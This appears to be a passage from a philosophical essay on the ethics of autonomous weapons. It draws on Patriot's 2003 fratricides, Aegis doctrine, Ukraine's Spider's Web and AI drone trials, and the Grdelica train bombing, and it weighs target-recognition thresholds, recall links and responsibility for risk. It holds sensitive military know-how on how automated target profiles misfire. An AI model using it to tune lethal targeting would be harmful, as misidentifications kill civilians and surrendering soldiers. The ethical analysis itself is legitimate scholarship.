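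The designers presumably also had a reason for making the criteria broad. A battery that ignores a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and crew, while a false alarm in an empty sky wastes one interceptor. That reasoning is sound when most objects that match the criteria are missiles, but in 2003 most were not. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in thirty days, amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. If, hypothetically, one sortie in a hundred flew with a silent transponder, there would have been about 410 such flights. The Board gives no such rate, but it says that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" and that this was no surprise after many training exercises. The criteria therefore treated a silent transponder as strong evidence of hostility when it was only weak evidence.

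A low error rate can be misleading here. There were about sixty Patriot units, so the Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Patriot fired by mistake at only a minute fraction of these, two aircraft: the Tornado and an American F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the rate of fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own side, as 18 per cent of engagements (two in eleven). The second rate is more relevant to whether a judgment was carried to its targets, because it counts only the occasions when Patriot fired.

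The Board still thought that Patriot had probably destroyed all nine ballistic missiles, and that a largely automatic protocol would be needed against a heavy attack. It recommended more operator control because the war differed from the one the system had been set up for.

### Rules that a ship's captain enters

The US Navy's air-defence system, Aegis, can also fire automatically. Scharre's *Army of None* describes how crews adapt it to a mission by entering what the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each statement selects tracks by features such as speed, altitude, heading and IFF reply, and sets what the system may do about them. In some settings the system waits for a person to approve a shot, and in the most automatic one it fires unless someone stops it. The captain approves the statements, and the crew can switch them on and off as the threat changes.

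A ship's captain off Kuwait in 2003 could have adjusted her weapon system to local conditions, as the British inquiry said should have been done for the Patriot battery. Knowing that Iraq had few ways of attacking from the air and that many friendly aircraft were flying, she could have required a closer match before the system fired, or a person's approval to fire on anything coming from the direction of the returning aircraft. In the open ocean, with a hostile bomber fleet approaching, she could have accepted more false alarms.

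This gives the transmission reply a better version of premise 3. The reply is weak for Patriot because the people who decided what a missile looks like were not thinking about Kuwait. An Aegis captain sets the criteria for the place where she will use them, with the latest intelligence, and has to answer for the result. But her judgment is still general, and she can only combine features that the designers gave her. If the sensors cannot show whether an aircraft is silent because its transponder is damaged or because it is hostile, no statement she enters will change that.

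Captains can also set worse criteria than designers do. An exhausted crew may enter a careless rule, and an engineer who has had years to test a profile may know much more about false alarms. The best arrangement is probably for the engineer to explain when the profile fails and the captain to decide whether those conditions exist where she is.

### What is established about Spider's Web

Designers train software on pictures to recognize the outline of a bomber on camera, rather than describing it in a doctrine statement. Many people took Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025, as a demonstration of this. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had smuggled small drones into Russia in cargo trucks, parked the trucks near air bases and opened their roofs by remote control.

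In an anniversary statement, *June 1, 2025*, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claims that 117 drones attacked four airfields and destroyed 41 aircraft. Three days after the attack, it had claimed that 41 aircraft were destroyed or damaged, according to Hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft*. Analysts at the defence publisher Janes compared video with satellite images and counted twelve aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged (*Operation Spiderweb*, 2025).

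Most accounts agree that people guided the drones, at least mostly. Pilots outside Russia watched live video and sent commands over Russian mobile phone networks, while open-source autopilot software kept the drones stable. In November 2026, UNN's *Those Who Work in the Shadows* again credited the hits to drone operators from the SBU's Special Operations Center "A".

The official claim about artificial intelligence is narrower than many retellings. Janes quotes the SBU as saying that some drones lost their signal and carried on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that the warhead went off automatically on reaching a designated target. The artificial intelligence could have been used only for navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone whose neural network works out its position by comparing the ground below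 with stored satellite images. A drone could use such a network to reach a marked parking place without recognising anything parked there.

The story that the drones had learned to recognise bombers comes from the press. On the day of the attack, Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here’s How* repeated a claim by the outlet Clash Report that Ukraine had trained targeting software on Soviet-era bombers in a museum at Poltava. The Express Tribune, citing the Kyiv Post, mentions hundreds of images. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also attributes the museum training to "reports".

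Kateryna Bondar, in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, infers from these reports that studies of the museum aircraft probably became training data for software on the drones, which could help pilots hit weak points such as missile pylons. She adds that no autonomous strikes have been publicly confirmed. Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, thinks machine vision may have guided the last part of the dive but finds no direct evidence of it.

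The operation is good evidence that pilots can attack from thousands of kilometres away, but poor evidence that software chose a bomber. A drone that lost its signal may have flown on to a place where planners had seen an aircraft, like a small cruise missile, or it may have looked for the shape of a bomber and dived at whatever matched, like a Harpy with a camera. Public sources do not establish which happened, or how often.

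### Drones that finish the attack after losing their link

The evidence is much firmer for terminal guidance, a more modest function in which software takes over for the last part of a flight. According to CEPA, Ukraine had fitted it to various short-range drones before Spider's Web. The main reason is jamming, which often cuts the operator's link just as the drone descends towards its target.

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government body that promotes military technology, announced the results of what they called the first large trial of such guidance against moving ground targets. Seven companies took part, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026). Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six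 companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in up to three attempts. The ministry also claimed that AI-guided hits in the war had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but nobody seems to have checked this figure independently.

The ministry adds that a human decides whether to use artificial intelligence. That may mean that a person picks each target, or only that a person switches the function on. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that soldiers will decide when to use the technology on particular missions, which fits either reading. The article is more specific about drones that intercept other drones, reporting that an operator locks on to the target and the interceptor then flies to it unaided.

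An operator who chooses the object makes a judgment about that particular object, and the software only has to keep tracking it. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and few situations change much in that time. This is therefore a strong case for the transmission reply, although such a drone hardly counts as an autonomous weapon under the definition used here.

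The case weakens if the drone loses sight of the vehicle. Suppose the truck drives behind a barn and a truck comes out on the other side. To continue the attack, the software has to identify this as the same truck, and its only evidence may be that it is the same kind of truck. If a second truck was already parked behind the barn, the operator's judgment about one vehicle has become a rule for attacking vehicles like it. The same substitution occurred with the Tomahawk anti-ship missile over hundreds of miles, and it can occur with a drone over a much shorter distance.

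Longer flights without a link make errors more dangerous. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one specialist warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own might make an error and endanger civilians or its own side. In the same article, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the computer compares camera images with examples people have uploaded, and does not understand the situation as an operator does. In December 2026, UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* reported the researcher Rob Lee's view that Russia was already sending drones with artificial intelligence against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, and that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors.

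### From "this bomber attacks our cities" to a number

Suppose a Ukrainian planner wants a drone to find bombers by itself, whatever happened on 1 June. She wants to destroy a certain aircraft because it launches missiles at Ukrainian cities, but no camera can detect that. She and the designers need to make several substitutions to get from her reason to a strike.

1. They replace the reason with a class. The aircraft that launch the missiles are mostly of a few types, such as the Tu-95, so "attacks our cities" becomes "is a Tu-95".
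2. They replace the class with pictures. Someone collects photographs and labels each one, 1 if it shows a Tu-95 and 0 if it shows anything else.
3. Training replaces the pictures with features. The software adjusts millions of numbers until its answers agree with the labels. It ends up responding to whatever patterns separated the two piles of photographs, perhaps swept wings and propellers, perhaps the concrete underneath.
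4. For a new image, the software combines the features into a score between 0 and 1.
5. Someone sets a threshold, and the drone attacks if the score exceeds it.

A simple version of the fourth step shows how little of the reason remains. Let *f*₁ to *f*ₙ be the strengths of the features in an image. The software computes *z* = *w*₁*f*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ + *b*, where training has fixed the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and converts *z* into the score *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). In training, the penalty for a photograph labelled 1 is −ln *s*. For a real Tu-95, this is about 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.95, so training adjusts the weights until Tu-95s score high. All these quantities concern the image or its label, so two aircraft that look the same get the same score, even if one bombed Kyiv the night before and the other has no engines.

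If the museum story is true, every aircraft in the training pictures from Poltava fit the label of bomber but not the reason for attacking bombers, because museum aircraft are not a threat. The software could still perform well at a Russian base, where most aircraft of that shape are in service. But the connection between shape and danger depends on where the planner sends the drone, so she is the one who has to know whether it holds.

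The connection was imperfect even there. The Insider cites an estimate by Emil Kastehelmi, of the analysis group Black Bird, that up to seven Tu-22M3 bombers were damaged and that some of them may have been unfit to fly beforehand. Destroying a grounded bomber can still make sense, because mechanics might repair it or take parts from it, but that would be a different reason from the planner's, and nobody could tell from the score which one applied. One of the twelve aircraft that Janes counts as destroyed was an An-12, a military transport. It was probably a lawful target, but "it launches missiles at our cities" was not true of it.

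Designers can bring the label closer to the planner's reason for attacking. They could train the software to look only for bombers with missiles under their wings. Janes describes footage of a drone flying beneath a cruise missile that hung from the wing of a Tu-95, so at least one aircraft showed visible signs of being ready to attack. Such labels would require more pictures and miss some unloaded bombers, but they would preserve more of the planner's intent.

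The threshold reflects a moral judgment. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a real target, *M* the harm of letting a real target go, and *E* the harm of striking the wrong object. The expected harm is *pM* from holding fire and (1 − *p*)*E* from striking, so striking is less harmful only if *p* is greater than *E*/(*M* + *E*). If the designers think a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed bomber, the threshold should be 0.9. They make that comparison once for every object the drone will see, but 0.9 may be too high at a remote bomber base and far too low near a civilian terminal.

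### When the pictures change

A program's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy, although all this assumes that a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to find a missile from images taken by one sensor at a slanting angle. When the Air Force gave it images from a different sensor, looking almost straight down, and had it search for several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was still about 90 per cent.

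Suppose a weapon with that fault used the threshold of 0.9, and only a quarter of the objects it attacked were real targets. The expected harm of each strike would be 0.75 × 9*M*, or 6.75*M*, compared with 0.25*M* for holding fire. By the designers' own weighting, attacking would be 27 times as harmful as holding fire. The weapon would be doing close to the opposite of what their careful moral judgment about acceptable error required, and nothing on the screen would show it.

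Armies seldom publish tests of this kind, and the Ukrainian trial of 2026 was not such a test. It used a single scenario, which was fair to the manufacturers but shows little about performance in fog, in snow or against a vehicle under a net. The pass mark of two hits in three attempts was also lenient. If a drone hits with probability *h* on each independent attempt, it passes with probability 3*h*² − 2*h*³. A drone that misses three times in ten would therefore pass 78 per cent of the time, and one that misses half the time would pass half the time. Six passes out of seven are compatible with a wide range of hit rates.

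More important, the published scenario includes no vehicle that the drones had to leave alone. The trial therefore tested only one side of tracking, whether a drone attacks when the object is a target, and not whether it refrains when the object is an ambulance of about the same size. Patriot shot down the Tornado because its criteria were good at identifying missiles but bad at excluding other objects. A trial against missiles alone would not have revealed that flaw.

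### A written rule and a learned one

People could read Patriot's criteria, which was one advantage over a trained network. The British inquiry could therefore identify the fault, which was that the programmers had based the criteria on missiles from all over the world, and recommend using only the ones Iraq had. An engineer could have found the same fault before the war, without anyone flying an aircraft, by asking what else descends towards a radar and fails to answer a challenge.

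If a trained network had made the mistake, investigators could have fed it altered flight paths and seen how the score changed. They would have learned roughly where the network failed, but probably not why. The fix would have been to train it on more examples, which might have created new faults elsewhere.

A learned profile can still track the facts much better than a written one. No one could write a rule that distinguishes a Tu-95 from an airliner at every angle and in every light, but a network trained on enough varied pictures may do it well. Within the range of conditions it was trained on, the network may satisfy both of Nozick's conditionals more often than any written rule. Outside that range it may fail abruptly, and the user may not know where the range ends. A written rule is usually cruder under all conditions, but its limits are easier to see.

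Like the officer's aircraft in the case of the abandoned bridge, neither type would detect that the user's reason had lapsed, so someone has to notice and withdraw the profile. The officer who launches the weapon can at least compare a written rule with what she wants, but with a learned profile, even the designers may know only the labels and the test results.

### The reply that soldiers also act on signs

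A defender of the transmission reply can object that this standard is impossible to meet. A gunner doesn't see hostility either, but infers it from a silhouette, the colour of a uniform or a flash on a hillside. If acting on a proxy for a reason means not acting for that reason, hardly any soldier has ever killed for the right reasons.

Past mistaken attacks support this. In the third Patriot incident that the Defense Science Board investigated, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing. Fear led members of the crew to misread this and report that it was diving towards them.

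Weapons and soldiers both rely on signs, but a soldier also has some idea of what a sign indicates, so she can discount it. A pilot who sees through a drone's camera that grass has grown around a bomber's wheels can conclude that the bomber has not flown for years and choose the one beside it, even if nobody foresaw the grass. Software could also learn to look for grass, but only after someone had thought of it.

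A pilot may not use this ability. If people flew the drones that hit the bombers Kastehelmi had doubts about, they either missed the signs or had other reasons for attacking. A pilot with a few seconds and a blurred picture may notice no more than the software detects, and over many attacks a well-tested profile might kill fewer people by mistake. That would be a strong argument for using the profile, but it would leave open whether the correct strikes reflected anyone's reasons for attacking those targets.

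Drones with the same target profile also tend to misidentify the same aircraft, whereas human pilots who make occasional errors mostly misidentify different ones. If one drone classifies a certain airliner as a bomber, the others will too, so adding drones does not provide an independent check.

Adding a person helps only if she has evidence that the target profile did not use. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. It also thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile, and the wider picture depended largely on equipment that had not yet arrived from the United States.

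## The Grdelica train: facts that arise after launch

Unlike the Patriot crew, the American aircrew who attacked a Serbian railway bridge on 12 April 1999 had a live picture of their target. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo and claimed that the bridge, which crossed the Grdelica gorge, was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. An airman guided the weapon towards the bridge by video. While it was in the air, a passenger train ran onto the bridge.

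A person was controlling the weapon, so it was not autonomous. But NATO had decided to destroy the bridge before anyone in the aircraft knew about the train. The airman's next actions show how much a person watching can add to an earlier decision.

### Two bombs

A committee reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Its report puts the attack at about 11.40 a.m. and gives this sequence of events.

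1. The airman launched the first bomb at a point on the bridge. A train with five carriages was approaching, on its way from Belgrade to the Macedonian border.
2. At the last instant he saw movement on the bridge. He could no longer divert the bomb, which cut the second passenger coach in half.
3. The bridge was still standing. He picked a new aim point, at the opposite end from where the train had come, and launched a second bomb.
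4. The train had meanwhile slid forward, and the second bomb hit parts of it too.

The committee counts at least ten dead and fifteen injured. Human Rights Watch's *Incidents Involving Civilian Deaths in Operation Allied Force* counts twenty dead, including three people reported missing, and names twelve of them, the youngest aged six.

Accounts differ on how long the airman had to react to the train. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told reporters the next day that the airman had less than a second, and showed them a video in which the train seems to appear from nowhere. According to CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?*, the video ran at nearly three times normal speed, which made the train look nearly three times as fast as it was. NATO blamed a software error and maintained that the crew could not have diverted the weapon anyway. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who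 analysed the footage, argued that the airman had much longer and hit the train on purpose. The committee rejected the claim that he hit it on purpose, because the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only after launch. It thought that, even on Wenz's timing, the airman probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, in a fast aircraft with other things to attend to.

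By Clark's account, the airman was staring at his aim point on a screen about five inches across. He may have failed to notice the train partly because he was concentrating on hitting the bridge, as his job required.

None of this explains the second bomb, because by then the airman knew about the train. Clark said the airman "believed he still had to accomplish his mission", and that smoke and cloud hid the bridge as the bomb came in. Clark also called the bridge relatively long, but the committee cites an estimate of 50 metres, roughly the length of two railway carriages, which left little room to hit the bridge without hitting the train. The committee's members disagreed about whether launching the second bomb involved an element of recklessness, and their report does not set out the two views. They agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the attack, and that they had no information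 pointing to criminal responsibility higher up the chain of command.

*Fire and Forget* (MacIntosh 2021), a defence of autonomous weapons, distinguishes between looking at a decision again and reversing it, both of which people call reconsidering. The airman seems to have looked again at part of his decision, since he moved his aim to the far end of the bridge. But he apparently reconsidered only where to strike, and treated the order to destroy the bridge as settled.

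An autonomous weapon instructed to "destroy the bridge, and if it still stands, strike again" would have done much the same as the airman. But the committee could argue about whether the second launch was reckless because a person who knew about the train had decided on it. If the weapon had been autonomous, the committee would have had to ask that question of whoever wrote "strike again", perhaps hours earlier and with no train in mind. The second bomb is also evidence that a human presence does not protect people by itself. The airman had too little time to save the train from the first bomb, and when he had time, he does not seem to have thought that stopping was an option.

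### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, or that the attack may be expected to cause civilian losses "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) concludes that the attack with the second bomb appears to have violated this article.

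The bridge was still a military target with a train on it, so the question was whether the expected losses were excessive. The committee admits that it is hard to weigh human lives against the value of a military objective. It doubts that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh them alike, and suggests leaving the judgment to a "reasonable military commander". Amnesty International points out that NATO never claimed that destroying the bridge at that moment was worth the likely deaths. That claim would have been hard to defend, because a later attack would presumably have cut the same supply route.

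The article is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon because it depends on something becoming clear to a person. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks the bridge while nobody is watching, and no one learns until afterwards that the train had arrived. On a narrow reading, no one has broken the rule, because nobody had the information that would have required them to cancel the attack, so an army could avoid the duty by not monitoring its attacks.

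A wider reading is more plausible. The duty to cancel would achieve very little if attackers had no duty to put themselves in a position to notice when to cancel. In discussing NATO's practice of bombing from above 15,000 feet, the committee says that air commanders must take practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilians. If an army could easily have kept a camera on the bridge and a radio link to the weapon, it should not be able to defend itself by saying that it could not see what was there. But what is practicable depends on the circumstances. Where the enemy jams every signal, keeping watch may not be practicable, and the army will have to decide whether to launch without it.

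### When the officer decides

A commander cannot act on facts that nobody could have told him. The Rendulic rule reflects this. It is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark as his army retreated through it in the Second World War. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) records his defence that the situation, as he then saw it, made the destruction militarily necessary. He feared a Soviet advance that never came. According to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making*, the American judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and ruled that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal.

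To apply the rule, a court has to know when the commander decided. With a rifle this is easy, because the soldier decides when he pulls the trigger and the bullet arrives almost at once. It is harder with the officer who sent her aircraft into the valley at six and killed the tank's crew at half past ten.

If she can recall the aircraft, she arguably keeps making decisions all morning. Suppose a scout radios her at twenty past ten that the crew of a tank on the valley road are surrendering. If she does nothing, she has decided to let the attack continue, and a court should judge her on what the scout told her. Rendulic was in a similar position because he could have countermanded his orders while his troops were carrying them out.

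If she cannot recall the aircraft, she made her last decision about it at six, and the scout's message comes too late to count against her. This seems to reward her for giving up control, because the less she can do after launch, the fewer facts a court can blame her for ignoring.

But the rule can protect her from being judged in hindsight about the tank and still let a court question her choice of weapon. At six o'clock she did not know about the surrender, but she did know that she would learn nothing useful for the next six hours and could not act on anything she did learn. That was part of the situation as it appeared to her at the time, so a court that applied the rule properly would ask whether a reasonable commander in that position would have launched at all, or would have set the aircraft to search for twenty minutes instead of six hours.

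### A person at the last moment

Some critics want to avoid the problem by requiring a human decision just before the weapon strikes. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer, argued for this in a 2014 essay subtitled *The Legal and Ethical Requirement That Humans Make Near-Time Lethal Decisions*. According to MacIntosh, she argues that the moment before the weapon takes effect is the last chance to reconsider, and that if no human decides then, moral and legal responsibility for the killing has arguably been abdicated. He compares this last chance to the final phone call to check whether a governor will stay an execution.

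Abdication seems too strong a word. The officer is still answerable for launching, and if she launched recklessly, doing something else at half past ten does not excuse her. The comparison with the execution supports a more modest point, that the most evidence is available at the last moment. Governors take that call at the last minute because new evidence may have come in.

Leveringhaus argues that a soldier can revise a decision to kill even without new evidence. Soldiers have often declined to fire at the enemy even under orders, and an army that sends an out-of-the-loop weapon instead loses this possibility. He thinks the loss matters even when the target is a combatant with no right to be spared, because killing can be permissible without being desirable.

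Leveringhaus anticipates the reply that modern weapons took most of this ability away long ago. His example is the NATO campaign in which the Grdelica train was hit. The pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they were bombing, and he doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. He answers that a bomber pilot still has to decide whether to press the button. The airman at Grdelica had to make that decision twice. Leveringhaus does not claim that people in this position usually hold back, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may differ little from existing ones when an operator has almost no chance to intervene. He also allows that saving enough lives could justify the loss of human agency, but the people who want to field the weapons would have to show that the gain was large.

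### MacIntosh's case for leaving a decision alone

MacIntosh thinks the demand for a human at the last moment is sometimes wrong. He imagines a user with morally good aims who picks the action with the highest moral expected utility, which is the sum of the moral values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He describes several situations in which this user should launch and then not reconsider.

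The most familiar reason to settle a decision at launch is that the user may expect to think most clearly then and to face confusion or temptation later. People reason the same way when they resolve in the morning not to have a third drink that evening. This reasoning has some force in war, because people under fire do make bad decisions, and a crew with one minute to identify a radar track may do worse than a planner with a week.

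But an officer planning calmly at six o'clock doesn't know what will be on the road at half past ten. An observer on the ridge may be frightened, but he can see the white flag. The user can often combine calm judgment with current information by deciding in advance what new facts would change her mind. Before take-off, the crew over Serbia could have agreed to steer the bomb to an empty stretch of riverbank if a train appeared, and not to attack the bridge until the train had gone. They might still have been too late to divert the first bomb, but the airman would not have had to work out in the cockpit whether his mission allowed him to wait before launching another.

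Another of MacIntosh's situations is resolute choice. The user threatens to attack unless the enemy meets some demand, and the threat works only if the enemy believes she will not back down. If the enemy refuses, she launches and lets the weapon finish. MacIntosh acknowledges that many philosophers reject this, since the threat has failed by then and carrying it out may do no good. He answers that in adopting the strategy she comes to care about carrying it out, so following through no longer goes against what she wants.

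Even if that answer is right, it applies to few of the killings in dispute. Nobody in the valley had made the tank's crew an offer. If somebody had told them to surrender or die, and they had surrendered, killing them would not have been resolute. They would have done what the threat was meant to make them do, and a threat gives nobody a reason to comply if those who comply are killed anyway.

Some weapons can't be recalled after launch. No one can recall a bullet, so anyone who insists on reconsideration at the point of impact would have to give up guns. Even where engineers could add a radio link for recalling a weapon, the enemy might use it to take the weapon over. MacIntosh concludes that the difference between a weapon that strikes in seconds and one that strikes hours, days or years later is "merely one of degree". That is true, but the length of the delay matters a great deal, because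 the area in which a moving target may be grows with the square of the flight time, as the example of the ship at thirty knots showed.

MacIntosh also makes a concession that greatly narrows his disagreement with O'Connell. He says that in any of these situations, the user might discover partway through that the facts are not what she thought, and might then be obliged to reconsider and perhaps abort. If she cannot recall a slow weapon, she may be obliged to warn the people it is going to hit.

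The user has a good reason to reconsider an attack if she learns after launch that many more people will die than she predicted. By that test, the train was a reason to reconsider the attack on the bridge. But if she knew at launch that compassion would tempt her to call the attack off, she should not give in to it later, because she has already taken it into account.

MacIntosh considers a harder case, suggested by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work. Someone may plan to kill, find that she cannot face it, and conclude that justice requires mercy. She now thinks any death is worse than she had supposed, though she has learned nothing new about how many there would be. MacIntosh replies that an experienced user may have no reason to expect such a lesson, and that she can often learn it afterwards by studying film or talking to witnesses and relatives. Learning it then would improve her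 later decisions but would not save the people she had just killed.

MacIntosh and Leveringhaus disagree about mercy largely because they have different kinds of attack in mind. MacIntosh assumes that the attack is morally the best thing the user can do, so relenting would be a mistake. Leveringhaus considers an attack that is permissible but not required, so a soldier who relents does nothing wrong. Leveringhaus's description is probably closer to most attacks on soldiers who pose no immediate danger, but MacIntosh's fits better when many lives depend on the attack.

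### What a way to recall the weapon is worth

Expected utility also gives a way to work out when the officer should want a recall link. Let *M* again be the harm of letting a real target go and *E* the harm of striking people she should not strike. The other quantities are:

- *q*, the chance that a fact arises after launch that makes the strike wrong;
- *c*, the chance that she learns of it in time and recalls the weapon;
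- *r*, the chance that she recalls the weapon by mistake when the strike would have been right;
- *h*, the chance that the enemy takes over the weapon through the link, and *H*, the harm this would do.

The link prevents an expected harm of *qcE* and causes an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*rM* + *hH*. It is worth having if *qcE* is larger.

Suppose that a wrong strike is 50 times as bad as a missed target, that she would catch four out of five bad strikes, and that she would wrongly call off one good strike in ten. Suppose also that the enemy has a one in a thousand chance of taking over the weapon, and that a takeover would do 100 times as much harm as a missed target. The link then prevents 40*qM* of expected harm and adds about 0.2*M*, so it is worth having if *q* is more than about one in 200. The chance of a disqualifying fact may well be lower than that in an empty stretch of ocean, but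 it is certainly higher on a railway line at midday.

These figures are invented, but the role of *c* does not depend on them. If nobody is watching the target, *c* is close to zero, and the link adds only danger. For the first bomb at Grdelica, *c* was very small even though a man was watching the screen, because he had only seconds to react. Requiring that someone be able to recall a weapon therefore does little good unless that person also has the information and the time to act on it.

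The formula also assumes MacIntosh's view of mercy, since it counts each decision by the officer to spare a soldier out of pity as a mistake. Leveringhaus would want to leave those cases out of *r*, which would make the link look better.

### Three ways to surrender

Some facts that arise after launch are more foreseeable than others. Suppose that at 10:25 the three soldiers in the tank decide to surrender.

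In one version, the officer has foreseen that a crew might surrender and has programmed the aircraft to hold off if it detects a white flag. The crew raise one, and the aircraft flies on. Nobody on her side knows they have surrendered, but her decision at six already included the right response. This is the strongest case for the transmission reply, since her judgment reached people she knew nothing about and they were spared.

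But she might also have foreseen a surrender without providing for it. If the aircraft cannot recognise a white flag, and she launches anyway because crews seldom surrender in that valley, she is gambling that this crew won't. Having considered the possibility does not help them. MacIntosh similarly criticises armies that lay mines with no plan for deactivating them when the war ends, since anyone can predict that it will.

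In another version, she could have foreseen what happened but did not. A week earlier, another section of her headquarters dropped leaflets telling tank crews to surrender by driving slowly along the valley road with their guns pointing backwards. She never asked about leaflets. The crew follow the instructions exactly, and the aircraft kills them. The Rendulic rule should not help her much here, because lawyers usually state it in terms of the information reasonably available to a commander, and she could have learned about the leaflets with a telephone call.

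The Grdelica train is the same kind of case as the leaflets. The aircraft's crew needed to foresee only that passenger trains use railway lines in the middle of the day, not that this particular train would come. Amnesty International argues that this aircraft or another could have flown over the area first, and waited if a train was coming. The people who set Patriot's criteria made a similar mistake by not allowing for a friendly aircraft whose transponder was silent.

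In a third version, the officer has done everything right, including checking the leaflets, and the designers have tested the aircraft on hundreds of white flags, sheets and shirts. The crew hang a white tarpaulin over the turret, but its new waterproof coating reflects infrared light in a pattern no one has seen before. The software classifies the reflection as the flash of a gun, and the aircraft dives.

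### Accident or imposed risk

Robillard treats unforeseeable harms like any other equipment failure, so he would call the deaths under the tarpaulin a "genuine accident". He seems right about blame. Nobody should punish the officer for not knowing about the coating, and nobody thinks rifles are objectionable in principle because one might go off by itself.

He would also be right that such deaths do not support the right-reasons objection, which concerns attacks that go as planned. But if he calls them accidents, he can no longer claim that anyone's judgment reached the people who died. The officer's reasons for attacking tanks explain why the aircraft was in the valley, but they do not justify what it did to a crew who had surrendered.

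The larger difficulty is that whether an event was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have foreseen that the aircraft would mistake this tarpaulin for a gun flash, but almost anybody could have foreseen that it would one day misread a surrender. Nearly every error by recognition software is therefore an accident if Robillard uses the narrow description, and hardly any are if he uses the broad one.

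Leveringhaus uses the broad description when he holds that people who launch an autonomous weapon knowingly impose the risk of surprises. Whether they act wrongly depends on whether the risk is reasonable. He thinks it may be reasonable in extremely remote places, but he generally considers such launches reckless elsewhere. He asks how anyone could be sure that an autonomous submarine would not mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. He also suspects that armies with precise weapons are tempted to take risks they would otherwise avoid. At Grdelica the first bomb was precise enough to hit where the airman aimed it, but by then the train had arrived there.

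To judge how much risk is reasonable, Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, meaning how reliable a system has to be, given what it is for, what it costs and who suffers when it fails. If a flood that comes once in 300 years sweeps away a bridge, and building a stronger one would have been a waste of money, the deaths may be nobody's fault. They also suppose that a malaria drug is acceptable if it makes no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. A single hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that tolerance level. The company is responsible for what happens to him, since it sells a drug that it knows can do this, but it may not be to blame.

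This view assigns blame sensibly in the case of the officer's aircraft. Suppose careful tests show that the aircraft misreads one surrender in 500, and a competent authority has decided, with good reason, that this error rate is acceptable. Then the deaths under the tarpaulin do not show that the officer was wrong to launch, though she is still responsible for them, as the company is responsible for what happened to the patient.

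The two cases differ in who benefits. The patient takes the drug to avoid malaria, while the surrendering crew gain nothing from the officer's attack on their own army. For Simpson and Müller, the main question about these weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly. One answer is that a crew might still be safer facing the officer's aircraft than a human gunner, if gunners misread one surrender in 50. That is an empirical claim, and tests like the Ukrainian trial of 2026 cannot support it, because they included no targets that the drones had to spare.

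Surrender is also the subject of Sparrow's best-known example, which Simpson and Müller quote. An autonomous aircraft, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow asks who could be tried for the war crime. Simpson and Müller answer that people remain responsible when they give a task to something not quite competent to do it, as an adult would who handed a learner the keys to a car and let him drive off alone. Unlike a weapon that misses a new fact, Sparrow's aircraft recognises the surrender and attacks anyway, which is as far from the officer's judgment as a weapon could get. She might be answerable for that attack too, even though she did not decide on it.

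### Answering for a risk

A defender of the transmission reply might try to fill the gap with the officer's responsibility for the risk. She knew that the aircraft would misread one surrender in 500, weighed that risk, launched, and accepts responsibility for the result. On this view, her judgment did cover the crew under the tarpaulin, because what happened to them was one of the outcomes she had considered and accepted.

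Sometimes a commander does make a judgment about deaths she does not want. Leveringhaus describes a man who bombs a munitions factory. The man foresees that people nearby will die, though he would gladly destroy the factory without hurting them. If he has considered how many are likely to die and honestly concluded that the number is not excessive, he has made a judgment about their deaths, even though it may be a bad one.

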